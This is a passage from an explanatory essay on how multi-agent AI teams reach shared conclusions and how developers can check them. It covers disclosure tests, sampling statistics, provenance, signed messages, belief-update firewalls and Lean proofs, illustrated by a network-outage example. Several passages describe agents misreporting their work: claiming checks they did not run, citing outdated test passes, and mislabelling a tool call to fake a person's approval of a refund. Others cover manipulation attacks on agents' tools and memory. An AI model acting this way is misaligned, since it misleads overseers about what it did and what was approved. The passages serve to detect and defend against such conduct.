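| Order of messages | Consensus |
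|---|---|
| Alice to Bob, Alice to Charles, Charles to Alice, Alice to Bob, Bob to Charles | There will be a lockdown, and transport will stop |
| Charles to Alice, Charles to Alice, Alice to Bob, Bob to Charles, Charles to Alice | There will be no lockdown, and transport will run |

The researchers used the first order, and applying their rules to the second produces the opposite forecast. Nobody received new evidence in either case. Alice had a memo about the lockdown, and Charles may have had only a hunch, but their messages don't include that difference. A router that delays one agent's report could therefore determine what a team believes without dropping or altering any messages.

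The convergence result doesn't apply to a team whose workers report to a writer and never hear back, because influence runs only one way. If the software agent and the network agent send the writer conflicting statements, the order of the messages may determine what the writer believes, while the two senders continue to disagree.

### When it helps to keep agents apart

If communication between agents spreads errors, a filter that limits it could help. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the best-known case for this with models of scientific communities, published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, as in the later one by Weatherall and colleagues, scientists compare two treatments. Each scientist tests the treatment that currently looks better and shares the results only with neighbours in a network.

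Suppose the better treatment does badly in a few early trials. If everybody sees every result, the whole community may switch to the worse treatment. Nobody then tests the better one, so no evidence can correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, some will miss the bad news and continue testing. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities settled on the better treatment more often than fully connected ones, though they took longer.

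Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when the treatments are nearly equal, the studies are small and there are few scientists. On easier problems, full communication is about as reliable and much faster. Since it is often unclear how hard a real problem is, they advise against concluding from these models that communities should communicate less.

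Both sides describe a setting where beliefs determine which evidence people collect. Agent teams sometimes work this way. If the coordinator tells everyone at 14:10 that the release is the likely cause, the hardware agent may stop reading temperatures before it gets to switch 7. Withholding that message would keep the search going. But if the hardware agent will read the same log whatever it believes, Zollman's mechanism gives no reason to withhold the others' findings from it.

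The evidence from language models favours complete separation over partial restriction. In Choi and colleagues' debates, sparse communication scored within roughly a point of full communication. Their plain votes and Liu's jury, in which no agent saw another's work before answering, did better on average than the methods they were compared with. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) adds that mixing model families made a consensus more informative, though agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

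Withholding agents' conclusions from one another protects their independence, but the same filter may also withhold facts. An agent that doesn't know the switch was hot may reach an independent but wrong verdict, and four others missing the same fact will confirm it. The five writers at the start of this section never spoke to one another, so they were independent as voters. But they all read the hardware agent's report that all devices were running, and their agreement couldn't make up for what that report left out.

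## Checks that a shared conclusion is justified

A sixth writer given the same reports as the other five would probably have blamed the release too. A developer has to examine the evidence behind the reports to find out whether the writers' conclusion is justified.

### Rerunning the decision with all the evidence

The most direct check is a disclosure test, in which the developer gives a fresh copy of the writer the ticket, the network logs, the temperature readings and the software errors, then compares its verdict with the original. If the copy concludes that switch 7 was at fault, the filters left out something decisive. This tests Lackey's full-disclosure condition experimentally, except that one agent reads the evidence instead of all the members discussing it. Full disclosure can have a large effect, as it did when researchers made agents in hidden-profile tasks share everything at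 the start.

A verdict can also change by chance, so the developer should run both versions several times. If the writer blames the release in nine runs out of ten with the reports and two out of ten with the full records, the filters probably explain the difference. If the counts were six and five, the difference would look like noise.

The verdict on the full records isn't always better, because models make more mistakes with long material. When the two verdicts differ, the developer can look for the responsible fact by restoring half of the withheld material, then half of whichever half changed the verdict, and so on. With 64 withheld facts, six rounds are enough to find a single decisive fact. The search can fail if two facts matter only in combination. For example, if the temperature of switch 7 is in one half and the manual's line about heat is in the other, neither half changes the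 verdict alone.

The test can't reveal facts that no agent gathered, or facts that disappeared with an agent's context. It also repeats any mistake built into the writer, such as an instruction to treat heat warnings as false alarms.

### How many handoffs to test

Testing every decision this way would cost more than sending everything to the writer in the first place, so the developer tests a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of all handoffs leave out something decisive. The chance that 100 random handoffs include none of these is

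(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If 3 per cent of handoffs leave out decisive information, a test of 100 handoffs has a 4.8 per cent chance of finding no such omission. A developer who runs this test and finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent. For larger samples with no decisive omissions, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of handoffs tested.

| Handoffs tested, with no decisive omission | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
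|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 100 handoffs does contain a decisive omission, the limit rises to 4.7 per cent.

The 3 per cent limit applies to a single handoff, and the risk is higher for a verdict that depends on several. With five handoffs, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of a decisive omission, 14 per cent of verdicts would be affected. The limit is also an average across all kinds of handoff. If only ten of the 100 handoffs came from hardware faults, the developer can say only that the rate for hardware faults is below 26 per cent. This is the generality problem again, but here the developer can respond by testing more hardware cases.

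The test may miss some omissions. If the fresh writer notices only 80 per cent of the decisive facts it receives, finding no omissions in a sample of 100 supports an upper limit on the omission rate of 3.7 per cent instead of 3. The developer also has to sample occasions on which an agent could have reported something, whether or not it did, because a sample of messages would leave out every case where the hardware agent stayed silent.

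Developers can limit the compute used for testing by checking only a random sample of decisions. If a test takes twenty times as much compute as an ordinary filtered decision, testing one decision in a hundred adds 20 per cent to the total. A developer might also test every decision where a mistake would have serious consequences, but should keep those results separate because they don't form a random sample.

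### Counting what gets lost

A disclosure test shows that something decisive went missing but doesn't show where. Sehgal and colleagues, who found the cut fields in the kernel traces, propose counting how much evidence remains at each of five boundaries. The right-hand column shows their scheme applied to the outage team.

| Boundary | How evidence or work can be lost | What to count in the outage team |
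|---|---|---|
| Produced to delivered | Software cuts a tool's result before the agent reads it | Temperature readings returned by the tool, and readings in the agent's context |
| Delivered to acted on | The agent runs out of steps | Checks planned, and checks finished |
| Acted on to retained | Older material drops out of the agent's context | Readings still in the context when the agent writes its report |
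| Retained to transferred | The agent doesn't pass on a finding | Findings recorded, and findings that reach the writer |
| Transferred to persisted | Nobody keeps the finding for later runs | Findings saved after the verdict |

The developer has to take the first count before the software cuts the output. Logs usually contain what the agent received, so they look complete even when half of a result is missing. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks and found two that cut tool output by position. One kept only the first 500 characters, and the other deleted the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. They found only one tool that cut at whole lines and reported the cut.

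The summary measure, yield, is the number of findings per computation. Restoring the cut lowered yield, but only because the agent ran more computations to reach the same number of findings. Yield therefore measures wasted effort better than missing evidence, and an agent with a perfect yield could still leave out the one finding that mattered.

Loss counts share this weakness. If the hardware agent reads 4,000 temperatures and forwards 12, it has withheld 99.7 per cent of them, which is fine if the other 3,988 are normal and irrelevant. The developer can use the counts to decide where to look, but someone still has to judge how much the lost material mattered.

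These checks work best with a rule that every agent must report the outcome of its search, even when it finds nothing. The report needs to state what the agent searched and distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "did not finish". The writer should treat a missing report as an unfinished search. This rule would have identified the 98 workers in the kernel-trace system that sent nothing. It adds a line of text per agent and requires storage for the counts. An agent can still claim that it checked all twelve switches when it checked only nine, so the developer should compare each report with a record of the agent's tool calls.

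### Tracing claims to their sources

Provenance is a record of where a claim came from and which agents passed it on. It is mainly used to detect repetition that looks like confirmation. Suppose all four agents in the outage team tell the writer that the errors began five minutes after the release, and that this fact multiplies the odds that the release caused them by 3. Starting from even odds, a writer that counts four separate confirmations multiplies the odds by 3⁴ and reaches a probability of 98.8 per cent. If the record shows that all four agents read the same ticket, the writer multiplies by 3 only once and gets 75 per cent.

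Bara proved that no rule that uses only the reports can generally separate repetition from confirmation. A provenance record adds the missing information about where each report came from. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes provenance systems, demonstrable competence and claims that others can test among the foundations for trusting agents that produce and spread knowledge. The paper proposes how such agents ought to work, but does not measure how much provenance helps.

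The record has to be detailed enough for the writer to see when two agents found different faults in the same log. It should therefore name individual lines, because if it names only files, the agents seem to have the same evidence. Even then, separate sources can share a fault, like the two sensors next to a blocked fan, so counting each source once doesn't always give it the right weight.

A message that influences an agent is harder to trace than one the agent quotes. Suppose the network agent reads the software agent's 80 per cent verdict, searches its own logs for signs of a bad release, and cites only the logs. The logs are genuine, but the verdict determined what the agent looked for. The developer could record everything in the agent's context as a possible influence, which would include the verdict but also a lot of material the agent ignored.

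A provenance record doesn't reveal facts that nobody reported. It is also only as reliable as its author, since an agent that invents a finding can invent the source too.

### Messages with evidence the sender can't forge

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages that takes this record-keeping out of the agent's hands.

1. The agent's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that the agent can't control. The signer records each call in a log that the agent can't edit.
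2. For important calls, another service outside the agent runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the records, then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven.

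To make tampering detectable, the signer computes a short digital fingerprint of each record, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing any record changes this final fingerprint. An agent can show that a record belongs to a log of a million records by attaching only 20 fingerprints.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 were lies of 16 kinds. Receivers that used it rejected 626 of the lies, accepted 76 with a warning that something was unproven, and fully accepted 10, or 1.4 per cent. With plain Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents, receivers accepted all 712. These results cover only the kinds of lies Ghosh chose, so they don't predict how many false claims would get through in a real team.

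In all ten failures, the sender cited outdated evidence that the tests had passed, although the code had since changed and the tests now failed. The record of the earlier pass was true and its signature was valid, but the protocol establishes only that something happened and doesn't show whether it is still the case.

A true record can also fail to support the claim for other reasons. A programmer can write a test command that reports success even when the tests fail. The protocol rejects such commands because a genuine record of that success would not show whether the tests passed. Some test programs also have options that run no tests and still report success, so Ghosh requires receivers to check that the command is one they accept.

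Approvals cause a similar problem, because agents name their own tool calls. An agent could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a call that reads a file, ask a person to approve the call, and then claim the person had approved the refund. An early draft of the protocol counted this claim as proven. The current version requires linked records of the call, the request for approval and the person's answer.

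Ghosh could write such rules because the protocol covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent connected to a particular host, and that it wrote a particular file. The claim that the release caused the outage is not one of these. The log could show that the software agent read the timeouts, but the protocol has no rule for inferring their cause.

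The protocol also can't prove that something is absent, because the sender chooses which records to attach. If Ghosh added a claim type for the status of devices, the hardware agent could prove that every device was running and attach nothing about temperatures. The protocol wouldn't catch this omission, because it is designed to catch false claims and the agent's claim would be true. A developer who can read the signer's whole log would at least see that the agent had made calls it didn't mention.

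Checking a message takes about a millisecond, so the main overhead is running the signer and the services that execute important calls. Everyone also has to trust the signer. If someone takes it over or steals its key, the guarantees no longer hold.

### Recording why a belief changed

Li, Wang and colleagues propose keeping an auditable record of each belief and having the system check every change before an agent acts on it. If the software agent raised its estimate for the release from 0.5 to 0.8, the record would link the change to the timeouts. A developer who later learned that a test script produced the timeouts could find every belief that depends on them.

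A component called the Cognitive Firewall would limit or reject changes with weak evidence, particularly when a message seems designed to exploit a weakness in the agent. Another would limit the influence of other agents' agreement. The proposed rule for an agent's new belief is

bₜ₊₁ = O(bₜ, S) + γλ∇log P(bₜ)

Here O(bₜ, S) is the belief the agent would reach from its old belief bₜ and the new message S. The second term pulls the agent toward the group's prevailing view, P, with strength λ. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces this pull when the agreement looks unreliable. γ depends on how independent the sources are, how much evidence supports the claim, whether the agents seem to be coordinating, and whether the agreement extends beyond one cluster of agents. For the five writers, γ should be near zero, because their agreement rests on one set of reports.

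The evidence for this proposal is still thin. Li, Wang and colleagues first ran simulations in which their safeguards made manipulation less successful, but they had chosen the rules for how beliefs changed, so these results mainly illustrate the design. They also tested a prototype. In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes from 67.9 to 8.2 per cent, and it wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. In 400 cases involving attacks on an agent's tools and memory, agents without the safeguard chose an attacker's tool 26 times, and the prototype stopped all 26.

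Those results are encouraging for blocking attacks, but neither test measured whether agents that agreed had independent evidence, so the results don't show whether the system can tell a justified group belief from an unjustified one. The outage team had no attacker. Even if its agents had recorded every change of belief correctly, the record would not have mentioned the hot switch, because that fact never reached the agents whose beliefs it should have changed.

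The records may also be wrong, because a language model converts each message into a proposed change and can misread the message or overrate its source. The researchers acknowledge that the extra layer could accumulate errors and block legitimate updates. A developer would need to test whether it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a team can sometimes produce a conclusion that others can check without seeing the discussion behind it. For example, agents can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the proof supports the theorem even if all the agents' messages are lost.

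Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents divided the work of proving the theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The agents split the work into "cards", each containing one statement and, once the platform accepted a proof of it, that proof. The cards formed a graph, with each card linked to the statements its proof relied on. Agents wrote statements, checked one another's statements and proved them in parallel. The finished project contained 29,511 theorems.

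An agent could use the statement on another card without reading its proof. This filters out a lot, but nothing the next proof needs, because what follows from a statement doesn't depend on how anyone proved it. The filtering did cause repeated work. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one in another file word for word.

Agents also reviewed statements before others tried to prove them. On the eleventh day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof. The review saved effort, but the theorem didn't depend on it, since the kernel would have rejected a proof of the false lemma.

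That evening the platform marked the final theorem as proved. When a colleague asked whether the job was done, an agent replied that the theorem was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This caution was appropriate because the platform had checked each card separately, assuming that the statements the card relied on were true. Two false statements that relied on each other could therefore both have passed, much as two agents can each cite the other as confirmation.

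The team therefore recompiled every card outside the platform, checked the graph for cycles, and built everything as one project. The build fails if the proof has any gaps or relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written version of Lean's kernel also accepted the whole proof. Before publishing, Anthropic removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping and weren't needed to support the theorem.

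The agents generated about six billion tokens of output to produce the certificate, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Checking the certificate takes much less computation, but a complete build still takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

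The agents began with a blueprint, a plan taken from the published literature. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show 108 milestones in this plan on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The agents worked through about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was a false step that Walter had published in 1986 in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The project had to prove the theorem another way. For decades, mathematicians had believed a true theorem on the basis of a proof with a gap. Their agreement hadn't revealed the gap, but the agents couldn't skip it because Lean requires every step.

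### What a certificate leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the team intended. This is easy for Fermat's theorem because a human wrote the statement and it takes only one line. A separate tool also confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file.

The classification takes more reading because its statement refers to sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type and 26 exceptional groups, each of which needs a definition. A loose definition can make a theorem trivial. If someone defined one family so broadly that it included every finite simple group, Lean would accept a one-line proof that the list was complete.

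A report that gives only a verdict can mislead even when the proof is valid, because the result's title may suggest a more general theorem than the one proved. Anthropic's proof includes results named after well-known theorems by Ribet and Mazur, but the agents proved only the special cases they needed. This doesn't weaken the final theorem, whose statement doesn't mention those results. But an agent on another project that received only the message "Ribet's theorem: proved" would think it could use the general theorem.

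The person checking must also look at what the proof assumes. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. It exploited a mismatch between Lean's definition of an operation on text and the compiled version of that operation. For the same request, the definition returned nothing and the compiled version returned a whole sentence. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

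The bogus proof relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean includes that axiom when it lists a proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. The full proof of Fermat's theorem had already passed the relevant check, because its build allows only the three standard axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing any Lean code written by AI before relying on it, and notes that for many of the papers OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet done this systematically.

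Most claims about the world have no such certificate. Lean could confirm that if switch 7 was above 80 °C and the manual is right about heat, then the switch had slowed down, but it couldn't confirm that the sensor was accurate or that the manual described this version of the switch.

A valid proof stays valid when someone adds another premise, so a mathematician can safely discard the agents' discussion. Evidence for a cause is different because a new fact can defeat it, as the traffic loss at 13:57 did. The outage team's discarded records may contain such a fact, so discarding them is a risk.

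The outage team's closest substitute is to test the conclusion directly. The shop could restore the old version of the software and see whether the errors stop. If they continue, the conclusion is probably wrong, even if the reports supported it. If they stop, the release is more likely to be the cause, though restarting the servers might have had the same effect. For many other decisions, such as choosing an evacuation route, a test like this would come too late or do too much harm.

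### Comparing the checks

Loss counts and source records are practical to keep for every decision, and a developer can use them to explain any case that fails a disclosure test. The last column of the table shows what each check would have contributed in the outage.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost | In the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure test | Omissions that change the verdict | Facts nobody gathered or kept, and mistakes the rerun repeats | A decision on the full records for every case tested | Would probably expose the hot switch, if the developer tested this case |
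| Loss counts and negative reports | Cuts, unfinished searches and silent agents | Whether the lost material mattered | Logging and storage | Would show that no temperatures reached the writer |
| Provenance | Repetition that looks like confirmation | Unreported facts, and faults that separate sources share | A source record for every claim | Would trace the time of the release to one ticket |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | False claims about what an agent did | Outdated records, omissions and claims about causes | A trusted service outside the agents | Would find nothing wrong, because the hardware report was true |
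| Auditable belief updates | Changes of belief with too little evidence | Evidence that never arrived, and badly judged sources | Extra processing, and some wrongly blocked updates | Would link the 80 per cent estimate to the timeouts |
| Machine-checked proof | Invalid steps and gaps | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | Writing the formal proof | Not available for the cause of an outage |
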